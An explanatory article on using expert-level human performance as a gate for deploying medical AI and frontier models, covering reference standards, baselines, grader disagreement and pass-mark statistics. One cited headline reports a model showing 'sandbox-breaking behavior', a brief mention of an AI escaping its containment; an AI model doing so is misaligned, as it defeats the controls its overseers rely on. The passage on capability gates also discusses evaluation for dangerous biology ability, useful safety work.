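# Expert human performance as a threshold for deploying medical and general-purpose AI

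## What a deployment gate is and what expert level means

Expert human performance is a common standard for deciding whether an AI system is fit for release. In medicine, Erping Long and colleagues reported in 2017 that an AI system outperformed clinicians at diagnosing childhood cataracts from cases already on file. Two years later, Haotian Lin and colleagues found in a randomised trial that the AI was less accurate than senior consultants (Genin and Grote, *Randomized Controlled Trials in Medical AI*, 2021). Developers of general-purpose models (models that can do many tasks their developer did not fix in advance) use the same standard. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on a test of practical virology where experts average 22.1%. Anthropic offers the model to the general public only with safeguards that block certain biology tasks.

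A deployment gate is a rule, set in advance, that specifies the evidence required before an AI system is released or used more widely. The definition includes wider use because much of the risk arises then, for example when a hospital extends a tool from one clinic to all of its clinics, or when a developer opens a model to everyone after first limiting it to vetted laboratories.

"In advance" also matters, because anyone who has already seen the scores can choose a bar to fit them. Actual rules are often vaguer than the definition. In November 2026, Anthropic judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was below the higher of its two biology thresholds. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but asked what higher number would have changed the verdict. A gate can also come too late. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* noted that public models had already been ahead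 of expert virologists for many months when testers established that OpenAI's o3 outperformed most of them.

### Right answers, rivals and two kinds of error

Genin and Grote describe how researchers usually come to claim that a medical AI performs at "expert level". The researchers train the system on images that medical professionals have annotated, then measure its accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of cases with a fixed way of scoring. Finally, they ask clinicians to classify the same images and consider the AI validated if it does about as well or better.

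The benchmark's labels are the reference standard, the best available determination of the right answer, against which both AI and people are scored. The clinicians' measured performance on the same task is the human baseline. The clinicians themselves are the comparator, the term for whatever a study compares the AI with. In another study, the comparator might be usual care or an earlier system. The reference standard and the comparator are easy to confuse because both may consist of doctors' opinions.

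A reference standard requires people to agree on the task. Early in the coronavirus pandemic, radiologists proposed different scales for the severity of lung damage, including 0 to 4, 0 to 6 and 0 to 25. In Stanford HAI's *When AI Reads Medical Images* (2020), Stanford radiologist David Larson uses this example to argue that the medical community should define the diagnostic task and manufacturers should only apply it. If each manufacturer uses its own scale, nobody can compare two products or compare either with a radiologist.

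Once each case has a right answer, a diagnostic test can be wrong in two ways. In an invented example, a test screens 1,000 people, of whom the reference standard classifies 100 as ill and 900 as healthy.

| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test flags | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Test clears | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test correctly flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it correctly clears, here 810 of 900, also 90%. Half of the 180 people flagged are healthy, because healthy people far outnumber ill people. Overall accuracy is also 90%, but it is nearly useless as a pass mark, because a test that cleared everybody would be right just as often, 900 times in 1,000, while missing every ill person.

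Now suppose a specialist sees the same 1,000 people, catches 80 of the ill (80% sensitivity) and clears 873 of the healthy (97% specificity). The specialist misses 20 ill people where the AI misses 10, but sends only 27 healthy people for needless follow-up where the AI sends 90. We can't say whether the AI has reached expert level until somebody decides how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed case. *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine* (Park, Jackson and colleagues, 2020) makes the general point that the acceptable standard of accuracy depends on the clinical consequences of each type of error. The developer can usually adjust the balance between these errors somewhat, since many systems produce a score and flag patients who score above a cut-off the developer chooses. A stricter cut-off raises specificity but lowers sensitivity.

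### Which expert, and at what

The least demanding meaning of "expert level" is the performance of the average specialist. Anthropic uses this standard for the Virology Capabilities Test, calling a model's score notable if it meets or exceeds the experts' average. That is a low bar because the test is so hard that the average expert gets nearly four questions in five wrong. A model can exceed that average by a wide margin and still miss two questions in five. The average also doesn't separate current models from one another. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives scores for 13 models on a related test about human pathogens, and all of them passed the expert reference of 31%, with scores between 48.3% and 61%.

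Beating the experts' average score is a weaker result than beating most individual experts. The evaluation of o3 compared the model with individual virologists. It scored 43.8% overall and outperformed 94% of the virologists on questions within each one's specialty.

The best specialist is another standard. Anthropic had outside experts try to get dangerous help from Mythos 5.1 and grade that help from 0 to 4. A 1 is comparable to a junior specialist with a year or two of experience, a 3 to a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 to a world-leading expert. The biology experts' median grade was 2, for help that saves an expert meaningful time. So in the same document, the model scores far above the average expert on a test but below a knowledgeable specialist as an adviser. The choice of expert explains part of that gap, but I suspect the task explains more. The test has short questions with known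 answers, while the experts were drawing up long plans, in which reviewers found order-of-magnitude scaling errors and dose figures that were guesses.

A panel's consensus is usually more accurate than its individual members. If three readers are each right on 80% of cases and err independently, their majority vote is right on 89.6%, because all three are right in 51.2% of cases (0.8³) and exactly two are right in 38.4% (3 × 0.8² × 0.2). Real readers tend to get the same hard cases wrong, so the gain in practice is smaller, but "as good as a specialist" and "as good as three specialists voting" are still different claims. If the panel's verdict is also the reference standard, the AI cannot score higher than the panel, because any case where the AI is right and the panel is wrong counts as an error by the AI.

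For a patient, the relevant comparison is often between the AI and whatever they would otherwise get, which may be a specialist, a general practitioner, or a place on a waiting list. The cataract trial compared the AI with senior consultants, so its result doesn't show whether the same AI would help in a clinic that has none.

Finally, a gate can use a fixed number derived from any of these. A performance goal is a number that a system must beat, set without a concurrent human group, as in the trial of IDx-DR, a system that detects diabetic eye disease. Fixed numbers are easy to reuse, but they can stop matching the human results they came from. The *Beam Model Technical Report* puts the expert reference on the Virology Capabilities Test at 21.1%, a point below Anthropic's figure. Anthropic also updated its version of the test in 2026. Two of its older models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos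 5, scored 0.59 and 0.56 respectively on the old version, and 0.55 and 0.59 on the new one. These differences don't matter for a model 36 points above the bar, but the choice of version could decide the result for a model within three points of it.

### Gates that open at expert level and gates that close there

Medicine uses minimum-performance gates, which a system passes if it is shown to perform well enough. Developers use maximum-capability gates for dangerous abilities. A system passes one of these if it is shown either to lack the capability to be dangerous or to have sufficient safeguards.

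The same score can therefore count for or against deploying a model. Help with troubleshooting virus experiments is useful both to legitimate researchers and to someone building a weapon. A hospital laboratory looking for an assistant would see a score of 58%, compared with an expert average of 22.1%, as a reason to adopt the model. Anthropic took the same score, alongside other results, as evidence that the model may be able to significantly help people with basic technical training make a known biological weapon.

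A model that fails the first half of a maximum-capability gate can still be released. GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's Critical level of cybersecurity ability, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a broad release with stronger protections. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are versions of the same underlying model, and that Fable, which everyone can use, has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that these safeguards block most biology research tasks, and that another model, Opus 5, answers instead. Organisations that want to use Mythos for such work have to apply.

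Comparing a model with the best specialist instead of the average one makes a medical gate stricter, but it makes a maximum-capability gate laxer because a more capable model can then stay below the threshold. Carrying this precaution over from medicine to a maximum-capability gate therefore reduces safety.

Weak testing has the same asymmetry. If a medical AI underperforms in a test, the likely result is a delay to a useful product, but a general-purpose model that underperforms in a test of dangerous ability may look safe when it isn't. Elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's best performance, therefore matters much more in tests of dangerous ability. In Anthropic's biology tests, for instance, refusals had lowered some scores, so the company took several results from an earlier version of the model without the usual safeguards.

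### Stages borrowed from drug trials

Medical validation rarely rests on one gate. A typical sequence is a retrospective test on existing records, simulation, supervised use, a trial, and then deployment with monitoring. This pattern comes from drug development, where laboratory and animal work is followed by phase 1 trials to establish dose and toxicity, phase 2 trials to look for early signs of efficacy and for side effects, a large phase 3 trial to test efficacy, and phase 4 monitoring of the drug on the market.

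Park and colleagues adapted those phases to medical AI almost one for one. In *Improving AI Software for Healthcare Diagnostics*, Larson, Rubin and Langlotz (2021) also followed the model of drug development and proposed four phases for software that reads medical images. The schemes correspond roughly as follows.

| Stage | Drug counterpart | Park and colleagues | Larson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
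| Retrospective test | Laboratory and animal work | Phase 0 | Feasibility |
| Simulation | Phase 1 | Phase 1 | Capability |
| Supervised use | Phase 2 | Phase 2 | Effectiveness |
| Trial | Phase 3 | Phase 3 | Effectiveness |
| Monitored deployment | Phase 4 | Phase 4 | Durability |

The comparator changes between phases. Park and colleagues want a human baseline in phase 0, so that developers can judge the accuracy of an algorithm that replicates a human task. By phase 3, the comparator is the standard of care. Because most tools assist clinicians rather than replace them, the trial should compare clinicians with the tool to clinicians without it. Matching experts in phase 0 does not establish how a system will perform in that later comparison.

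Larson and colleagues add a comparison that doesn't involve an expert. They would have a third party run the algorithm on a reference test set, then compare its performance at each real clinic with its results under controlled conditions. According to Stanford HAI, Larson worries that an algorithm that is usually right is much easier to make than one that is almost never wrong. An algorithm that is only usually right could still have an average score at expert level.

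Other schemes use different stages. *Deployment of machine learning algorithms to predict sepsis* applies the SALIENT framework to hospital warning systems. This framework puts a silent trial between the retrospective study and the pilot. In a silent trial, the system runs on current patients' data, but clinicians do not act on its output. *Developing a Framework for Self-regulatory Governance in Healthcare AI Research* describes South Korean guidance that places an ethics review and dataset creation before four stages that correspond to the drug phases.

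The drug analogy has limits. Drug trials typically enrol more patients at each phase, so the number of patients is a fair guide to how far a drug has progressed. *From scanner to scalpel* points out that this number is a poor guide for AI, because developers may train an algorithm on millions of past cases and still have no evidence from live use. A drug also acts on the body, whereas most medical AI acts through the person who reads its output, and Park and colleagues conclude that nobody can assess such a tool apart from its intended users. They add that when a system keeps learning after release, a change in the data or the model may require evaluators to repeat several phases at once.

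## Choosing the human experts and measuring them

Three studies of ophthalmologists looking for diabetic retinopathy, the eye disease that IDx-DR detects, found average sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73%. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018), which reports the IDx-DR trial, cites all three. They used the same reference standard, an established scale for grading photographs of the retina. IDx-DR found 173 of the trial's 198 fully analysed participants with more than mild disease. Ophthalmologists with 33% sensitivity would have found 65 of them, and those with 73% would have found 145.

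The 34% sensitivity comes from *The sensitivity and specificity of single-field nonmydriatic monochromatic digital fundus photography* (Lin, Blumenkranz and colleagues, 2002). An ophthalmologist examined each of 197 patients through dilated pupils, and the researchers compared the findings with seven stereoscopic colour photographs. The examination missed about two-thirds of the patients who needed referral, mostly because it is poor at detecting early disease. Its specificity was 100%, so no patient had needless follow-up. A single digital photograph, read at another site, had a sensitivity of 78% and a specificity of 86%. The low human figure is therefore at least partly due to the method of examination rather than the doctors' skill.

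An AI with a sensitivity of 50% would outperform the ophthalmologists in two of these studies and fall far short of those in the third. Averaging the three figures to get about 47% doesn't help, because the studies had different patients and no group of ophthalmologists performed at that level. Anyone who bases a pass mark on a human baseline needs to record the conditions under which it was measured, and needs a specificity as well as a sensitivity. The mark may also have to be well above the experts' performance, because a system that misses two-thirds of the disease could pass under a rule of "as good as an ophthalmologist". The sensitivity goal for IDx-DR was 85%, higher than any of the three human figures.

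### Which experts, and on what terms

In 2025, Kevin Wei and colleagues used the literature on measurement and AI evaluation to draw up a checklist for human baselines, then applied it to 115 baselines in published evaluations of AI models. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites their work on several recurring faults in such baselines. Samples are often too small to give a stable estimate, recruitment can bias them, and researchers sometimes shorten the human version of a test to save money. Some developers also claim that a model is "above human average" without saying which humans they mean.

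STREAM is a standard for how developers report tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities. For each item, it sets a minimum level of detail and a fuller level that earns full credit.

| What the report covers | Minimum | Full credit adds |
|---|---|---|
| The people tested | Number and qualifications; for experts, their field and their education or experience | How the evaluators recruited them, including likely sources of bias |
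| Their results | Summary statistics | Uncertainty, the reason for choosing those statistics, and differences from the AI's test |
| Their working conditions | Time allowed and resources available | How the evaluators motivated them, time actually spent, and any problems |
| If there is no human baseline: why not | A brief justification | Supporting details, such as estimated cost |
| If there is no human baseline: what replaces it | Another way to interpret the score | Why that comparison is valid, and its main uncertainties |

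McCaslin and colleagues expect that most good reasons for having no human baseline will be either that testing people is infeasible because of cost, law or safety, or that it is uninformative, for example because weaker models already score far above experts. A panel of specialists can then agree on what score would be worrying. A developer whose model is behind the frontier can instead compare it with a more capable model. The risk of this comparison is that each model looks acceptable beside a stronger one while absolute ability keeps rising.

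STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a badly chosen group of experts would still earn full credit if it were fully described. Even so, developers have not reported consistently. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three frontier model reports from spring 2025 with STREAM and found that many details appeared in only some of the reports, and a few appeared in none.

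Researchers first choose which population of experts to measure. Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, list some of the options for a medical baseline: average or expert physicians, generalists or subspecialists, community or academic doctors, and doctors with more or fewer years in practice. A good description shows which of these the researchers picked. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, for instance, describes 22 readers accredited by the English screening programme (18 radiologists and four consultant radiographers). They had between 3 and 36 years of experience and read between 2,300 and 15,000 examinations a year. Only one had used AI before. A hospital whose readers see 1,000 examinations a year can tell that this baseline probably doesn't represent its own readers.

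Recruitment affects which members of that population take part. Experts who know the researchers, work at one institution or have time to spare may differ from their colleagues. Pay and motivation affect how hard they try. As an example of what would earn full credit, McCaslin and colleagues describe a hypothetical study in which 15 experts have eight hours each and receive $200 an hour, plus up to $200 more for a high score. They warn that a poorly motivated group gives an artificially low baseline, which could make a model look more dangerous than it is. The same mistake is worse in medicine, where a low baseline makes a minimum-performance gate easier to pass, so an AI could reach patients because it was compared with tired or bored doctors.

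Good experts may also become harder to afford. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that a test question distinguishes between models only if its difficulty is close to their ability. As models improve, very few people can write useful questions. In their data from micro1, a platform with more than a thousand credentialed professionals, work that needs a lot of judgement carries a pay premium. They also conclude that the cost of replacing worn-out questions will rise ever more steeply, but this is weaker evidence because they assume this in their model rather than deriving it.

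### Tools, time and test items

Giving people and AI identical conditions can be unfair to people. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, with and without web search. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 with search and 46 without. The researchers note that a human could not attempt one of the problems without looking up the paper that explains its notation. Banning reference works would have hindered a physicist far more than the agent. A comparison used as a deployment gate is more useful when each side has the resources it would have at work.

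No physicists attempted the 50 problems as a comparison group. Chandra and colleagues estimate that a world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less without AI, and they conclude that the best agents now match world experts at such calculations. The agents' scores support a strong claim about their accuracy, but the comparison with experts depends on the estimate, because nobody measured how often an expert working for a day makes a mistake.

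The choice of test questions can favour either the experts or the AI. If evaluators discard every question that current models answer correctly, the test will overstate how well experts perform relative to AI. Chandra and colleagues kept the problems that agents could solve because they wanted a sample of real research calculations. Matching questions to each expert's specialty, as in the virology baseline, raises the human score and therefore the threshold the model must reach.

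Medical researchers often increase the share of ill patients in a study, because sensitivity can be measured only on people who have the disease. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* describes 500 mammography cases, half of them cancers, read by 17 radiologists: four consultants, four senior radiologists and nine residents. In ordinary screening, fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer. The extra cancers keep the number of cases manageable, and the three levels of experience let the researchers check whether radiologists differ too much to be treated as one group. However, readers who expect a lot of cancer may flag more cases than they would in a clinic, so the sensitivity and specificity measured in the study may not hold there.

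### Four experts and 300 cases

Suppose a gate compares an AI with specialists, and four specialists each read the same 300 scans. The specialists are right 80% of the time on average, and the AI 84%. If all 1,200 human readings were independent, the standard error (the typical distance between the measured average and the true one) would be √(80 × 20 ÷ 1,200), or 1.15 percentage points. The 95% interval for the specialists' average accuracy would run from about 77.7% to 82.3%, and the AI would appear to beat specialists in general.

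The readings are not independent, because some specialists are better than others and some scans are hard for everybody. The variance of a single reading is 80 × 20 = 1,600 squared percentage points. Say that 64 of this comes from differences between specialists, which means that their true accuracies have a standard deviation of 8 points. Another 600 comes from differences between scans, and the remaining 936 from everything else, such as a good specialist stumbling on a particular scan. With m specialists and n scans, the variance of the average is

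64/m + 600/n + 936/(m × n).

For four specialists and 300 scans, the squared standard error is 16 + 2 + 0.78 = 18.78, so the standard error is 4.3 points. The 95% interval now runs from about 71.5% to 88.5%, and the AI's 84% is well inside it. Even this interval is too narrow, because it treats the 8-point spread as known. If the researchers estimate the spread from the same four people, the margin grows from 8.5 points to 12 or more on each side.

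| Specialists | Scans | Variance from specialists | Variance from scans | Other variance | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 300 | 16 | 2 | 0.78 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 3,000 | 16 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 150 | 8 | 4 | 0.78 | 3.6 |
| 8 | 300 | 8 | 2 | 0.39 | 3.2 |
| 16 | 300 | 4 | 2 | 0.20 | 2.5 |

Using ten times as many scans barely makes the baseline more certain. Eight specialists reading 150 scans each give a more certain baseline than four reading 300 each, for the same total work. Because the AI reads the same scans as the specialists, comparing them cancels out some of the variation between scans but none of the variation between specialists.

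Real data show the same pattern. In *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, Hillis and Schartz (2018) used results from five radiologists and 114 patients to plan a comparison of two kinds of MRI. They wanted an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 in the area under the curve, which measures how well readers separate ill patients from healthy ones (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Six radiologists would need 170 cases and five would need 213. With three, even 2,000 cases would not be enough. These numbers are for comparing two imaging methods, so a study comparing AI with people would need its own calculation. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers, and preferably more, for any conclusion about readers in general.

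A narrower claim needs less evidence. If the claim covers only those five radiologists, 126 cases are enough to test whether one method is better. Likewise, a hospital that wants to know whether an AI beats the four specialists it employs can drop the 64/m from the formula, but a regulator deciding for a whole country can't.

Researchers make the same error when they count reviews instead of reviewers. *StudentBench* (2026), an evaluation of AI tutors, collected 2,028 reviews from 51 experts. After the analysis accounted for experts who wrote several reviews and student tests that were reviewed more than once, Anthropic's Opus 5 no longer differed significantly from the older Opus 4.8 in planning or in the ranking across all eight criteria.

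### Who marks the answers

Multiple-choice answers can be scored with a key, but somebody has to judge a treatment plan or a conversation with a patient. Differences between graders then add to the variation among the experts being graded. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026), four raters compared the AI with human audiologists on 58 simulated cases. The AI led by 1.35 points on the study's composite scale, but by only 0.64 in the scores of the rater who favored it least. When the researchers left out each rater in turn, the lead stayed between 1.10 and 1.60. This is good evidence that the direction of the result didn't depend on one person, but if deployment had required a lead of 1.5 points, whether the AI passed would have depended on who was on the panel.

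Graders sometimes disagree too much for a comparison to be meaningful. *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026) compared AI agents with and without added skills on a cancer research task. The two versions differed by less than the average disagreement between experts rating the same output. The researchers recommend using more experts, training them with example answers, and having them settle disagreements through discussion.

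Training may not help if the experts disagree on principle. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI answers about mental health and agreed least on the highest-stakes items. When they rated whether an answer kept to proper boundaries and gave ethical disclaimers, the reliability of a single rater was 0.087 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A second coefficient, on which zero means agreement no better than chance, was −0.203. The experts disagreed about what an AI should take on, so an average of their ratings would match no clinician's standard. Whoever sets the deployment threshold has to choose a standard first.

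### When experts write the answer key

An AI loses marks wherever it is right and the experts' answer key is wrong, so it can score below a less accurate human. Suppose the key to a 300-case test is wrong on 15 cases. A perfect AI disagrees with the key on all 15 and scores 95%. A human expert with the same training as the people who wrote the key makes the same mistake as the key on 12 of those cases, gets the other three right, and makes nine mistakes elsewhere. The expert loses marks for the nine mistakes and the three correct answers, and so scores 96%, despite a true accuracy of 93%. The test wrongly ranks the expert above the AI, and adding more cases with the same error rates would make that ranking look more certain.

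This happened to some extent in *TheoPhysEval*. Chandra and colleagues at first marked GPT-6 Astra wrong on several problems it had solved. They checked with the experts who had supplied the problems and found subtle errors in the original solutions. Astra's answer matched the corrected solution each time. Two other problems left a convention unspecified, so the researchers widened the answer key to accept the alternatives they saw. The only problem Astra failed in the end asks for an equation that produces a given curve, and its solution depends on some play on the question's wording.

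The corrections make the final score of 49 out of 50 more accurate, but evaluators should not use the same procedure unchanged for a deployment gate. If they recheck only the answers that a system gets "wrong", they will find the errors in the key that hurt the system but miss those that help it, because an answer that repeats the expert's mistake is never reviewed. Evaluators can address this by also rechecking a random sample of the answers that agree with the key. The reviewers should not know which answer came from the AI.

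Adjudication, in which further experts settle disputed cases, works best if those experts have better information than the people and systems under test. In the IDx-DR trial, three readers at a specialist centre graded each patient's photographs without seeing the AI's output, and their majority grade became the reference answer. Certified photographers took these photographs, which covered more than twice as much of the retina as the images the AI received from clinic staff with four hours of training. IDx-DR reached 87% sensitivity in the trial, whereas an almost identical system had reached 97% in an earlier laboratory study, where experts set the reference answers using the same images as the AI. Abràmoff and colleagues give the better reference answers in the trial as one likely cause of the drop, along with lower image quality in the clinics and a less selected group of patients.

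An optical scan that measures retinal thickness found swelling at the centre of the retina in 19 participants, but even that panel had identified only six of them from photographs. Better measurement corrects this kind of error, but more votes on the same photographs would not.

Later outcomes can improve on expert opinion because they show what happened to the patient. A biopsy, or a cancer that appears within a few years, shows whether a mammogram reader was right. But outcomes take time to collect, and the missing ones are not random. Doctors usually take biopsies only from people who have been flagged, so a cancer that both the AI and the radiologist missed may enter the data as a healthy case. Treatment also makes outcomes harder to interpret, since a patient who stays well after treatment may have been ill or may never have needed it.

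Answers that a program can check don't need a human grader, but they may still need an answer key written by an expert. Chandra and colleagues asked for numbers even when a formula was the natural answer, so that the program wouldn't have to judge whether two expressions were equivalent. It still compared each answer with an expert's number, and some correct answers were marked wrong as a result. Formal mathematical proofs are less prone to this error because a computer checks each step, but few clinical questions have answers that can be checked this way.

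### AI graders calibrated to physicians

An AI grader could mark thousands of open-ended answers for the price of a few dozen physician reviews. To test whether AI graders agree with physicians, Buckley and colleagues assembled 9,217 scores that 11 physicians had given to answers from 160 clinicians and nine AI models. They first gave three general-purpose models only the published marking schemes. Each model fell short of the physicians' level of agreement with one another on at least one of the five tasks. On one set of diagnostic cases, the physicians' average score was 74%. Gemini 3.1 Pro also gave 74%, but GPT-5 gave 59% and Claude Opus 4.6 gave 57% for the same answers. With a pass mark of 70%, the answers would have passed if graded by the physicians or Gemini and failed if graded by either of the other two models. Newer models have since replaced all three, but a gate's owner would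 have to repeat the comparison for each new grader, because a model that was harsh on one task was lenient on another.

Calibration substantially improved agreement with physicians. Buckley and colleagues trained a smaller open model, PrecepTron, on physicians' scores for between two and 46 cases per task. Its agreement with physicians on difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* rose from 82% to 92%, the same as the physicians' agreement with one another. It reached the physicians' level on three of the five tasks. On the diagnostic cases that had divided the general-purpose models, agreement rose from 46% to 61%, still short of the physicians' 67%. Scores counted as agreeing if they were within one point on a five-point scale, or within 10% on the other tasks. That tolerance is adequate for comparing large groups of answers but too loose for deciding a case near the pass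 mark.

PrecepTron also reproduced the main findings of five published studies without new human grading. Because it had learned from the physicians whose scores produced those findings, this shows that it can imitate a panel, not that the panel was right. Buckley and colleagues say that the grader inherits its panel's preferences and biases. Scores also depend on the marking scheme. When GPT-5 saw only the first 50 tokens (roughly 40 words) of a journal case, it was credited with solving 42% of cases if the correct diagnosis could appear anywhere in a list of ten, and 12% if it had to come first.

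A calibrated grader makes n in the earlier formula very large at low cost, but it does not increase the number of physicians behind the standard. A developer could train separate graders on generalists and specialists, or on doctors from different hospitals, and see whether the verdict changes. Buckley and colleagues suggest this kind of swap. It would show whether the gate depends on its panel, but all the graders may still mark down an answer that is better than any of the panels can recognise.

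## Setting the pass mark and testing against it

An AI that is right on 82% of test cases may have a true accuracy below 80%, because its score depends on which patients were sampled. A pass mark therefore needs a number and a rule for handling uncertainty. The usual rule uses the 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it contains the true value in 95% of repeated studies. The system passes only if the whole interval is above the number. Under this rule, a system whose true performance is exactly at the number has a 2.5% chance of passing by luck.

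Pass marks come in three forms. In the table, p is the AI's true performance, h is the human comparator's, p₀ is a fixed number, and Δ is the non-inferiority margin, the furthest the AI can fall below the comparator and still pass. The data must rule out the null hypothesis, H₀, for the AI to pass.

| Form | H₀ | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Performance goal | p ≤ p₀ | The AI is better than a fixed number |
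| Superiority | p − h ≤ 0 | The AI is better than the comparator |
| Non-inferiority | p − h ≤ −Δ | The AI is not worse than the comparator by Δ or more |

A performance goal suits a task with a firm reference standard but no stable human baseline, such as examining the retina. A superiority test suits an AI that adds cost or risk to a service that already works. A non-inferiority test suits an AI with some other advantage, such as speed or price, but only if the comparator is known to be good, because showing that an AI is no worse than poor readers establishes very little. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* explains that the method assumes strong evidence already supports the comparator.

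In its 2013 guidance on device studies, the FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, advises caution with performance goals. It prefers that neither the manufacturer nor the agency set the goal alone, and warns that a goal can become obsolete as technology improves. It also suggests asking whether any device that met the goal would prove safe and effective in a well-controlled study.

A pass mark for a diagnostic system usually needs a minimum sensitivity (se₀) and a minimum specificity (sp₀). *A Seamless Design for the Combination of a Case–Control and a Cohort* gives the standard null hypothesis as se ≤ se₀ or sp ≤ sp₀, where se and sp are the system's true sensitivity and specificity. The system has to beat both minimums, so a high score on one cannot make up for a low score on the other. This also makes it harder for good systems to pass. If a system has a 90% chance of passing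 each test, and the two results are independent, it has an 81% chance of passing both.

### The IDx-DR trial

Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten US primary care practices. None had a previous diagnosis of diabetic eye disease. Of the 892 who completed the procedures, 40 lacked a full grading from the reading centre that supplied the reference standard, and the AI could not grade another 33 because their images were too poor. That left 819 people for the main analysis, 198 with more than mild disease and 621 without.

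The null hypotheses were a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. The researchers calculated the sample size by assuming a true sensitivity of 85% and a true specificity of 82.5%. They allowed a one-sided error of 2.5% on each test and wanted power, the chance that a system with the assumed performance passes, to be at least 85%. This required 149 people with the disease and 682 without. At those sample sizes, such a system would pass on sensitivity about 85% of the time, on specificity about 90%, and on both about 77%.

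| | Null value | Planning value | Result (95% interval) | Rules out null value? | Rules out planning value? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% (81.8–91.2%) | Yes | No |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% (88.3–92.7%) | Yes | Yes |

Abràmoff and colleagues report that the system exceeded a sensitivity endpoint of 85%. The estimate was above 85%, but its confidence interval extends down to 81.8%, so the trial doesn't show that the true sensitivity is above 85%. The system found 173 of the 198 participants with disease. It needed to find about 161 (81%) to rule out a true sensitivity of 75% or lower, and would have needed about 179 (90%) to rule out 85% or lower. A requirement of "85% sensitivity" doesn't specify which of these tests applies. The 75% that the trial ruled out is only slightly above the 73% in the most favourable of the three studies of ophthalmologists.

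Missing data weaken the result somewhat. In a worst-case analysis, the researchers assumed that the AI was wrong about all 40 participants without a full grading. Sensitivity fell to 80.7%, with a published interval of 76.7% to 84.2%, which still excludes 75%. But 80.7% is about 173 of 214 diseased participants, and a standard interval for those counts runs from roughly 75% to 85%, so the worst case is closer to failing than the published interval suggests.

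Recruitment may also have raised the AI's measured sensitivity. Partway through the trial, the researchers began seeking out people with poorly controlled blood sugar to find enough cases, and 101 of the 198 participants with the disease came from this group. The researchers corrected the specificity for this but not the sensitivity. If these participants had more advanced disease, which the AI detects more reliably, its sensitivity among ordinary patients would be lower than the trial's figure.

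Sensitivity fell from 97% in the earlier laboratory study, which shows the danger of planning a trial around laboratory results. Suppose a developer had expected 97% and tested the AI on 22 diseased patients, with a null value of 75%. To pass, the AI would have to find at least 21 of them. A system with 97% sensitivity would pass 86% of the time, but one with 87% sensitivity would pass only 20% of the time, even though its sensitivity is well above 75%.

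### A non-inferiority test in numbers

Suppose that experts are right on 80% of cases, the AI is right on 82%, and the margin is 5 percentage points. The researchers want 90% power and will give the AI and the experts separate groups of cases. The number of cases needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × [h(1 − h) + p(1 − p)] ÷ (p − h + Δ)².

The 1.96 corresponds to the 2.5% error and the 1.28 to the 90% power. The terms in square brackets are the variances, 0.16 for a single expert answer and 0.1476 for a single AI answer. The distance between the true difference and the failing line is 2 + 5 = 7 points, so the denominator is 0.07 squared. This gives about 660 cases per group. If the AI is only as good as the experts, the distance shrinks to 5 points and the trial needs about 1,345 cases per group.

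| AI's true accuracy (experts 80%) | Margin 2.5 points | Margin 5 points | Margin 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 1,597 | 660 | 225 |
| 80% | 5,380 | 1,345 | 337 |
| 78% | 139,371 | 3,872 | 545 |

Overestimating the AI's performance therefore makes a trial too small, and choosing a generous margin reduces the number of cases it requires. If the trial measures sensitivity, only patients with the disease count towards the sample size, so reaching 1,345 cases of a disease that affects 1% of those screened would mean screening about 134,500 people per group. The formula also ignores differences between individual experts.

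If the trial with 660 cases per group produces the expected scores, the interval for the AI's lead runs from −2.2 to +6.2 points. The whole interval is above −5, so the AI is non-inferior, but it includes zero, so the trial has not shown that the AI is better. With much larger samples, a trial can show that an AI is both non-inferior and worse. If the AI scored 77% and the experts 80%, with 10,000 cases in each group, the interval would run from −4.1 to −1.9, which is entirely above −5 but also entirely below zero.

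Having the AI and the experts read the same cases usually saves work. If each is right on 80% of cases, and exactly one is right on 16% of cases, about 673 cases in total are enough. *Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department* compared an AI with emergency clinicians on the same heart tracings. The AI's sensitivity and specificity for heart attacks both had to be within 5 points of the clinicians'.

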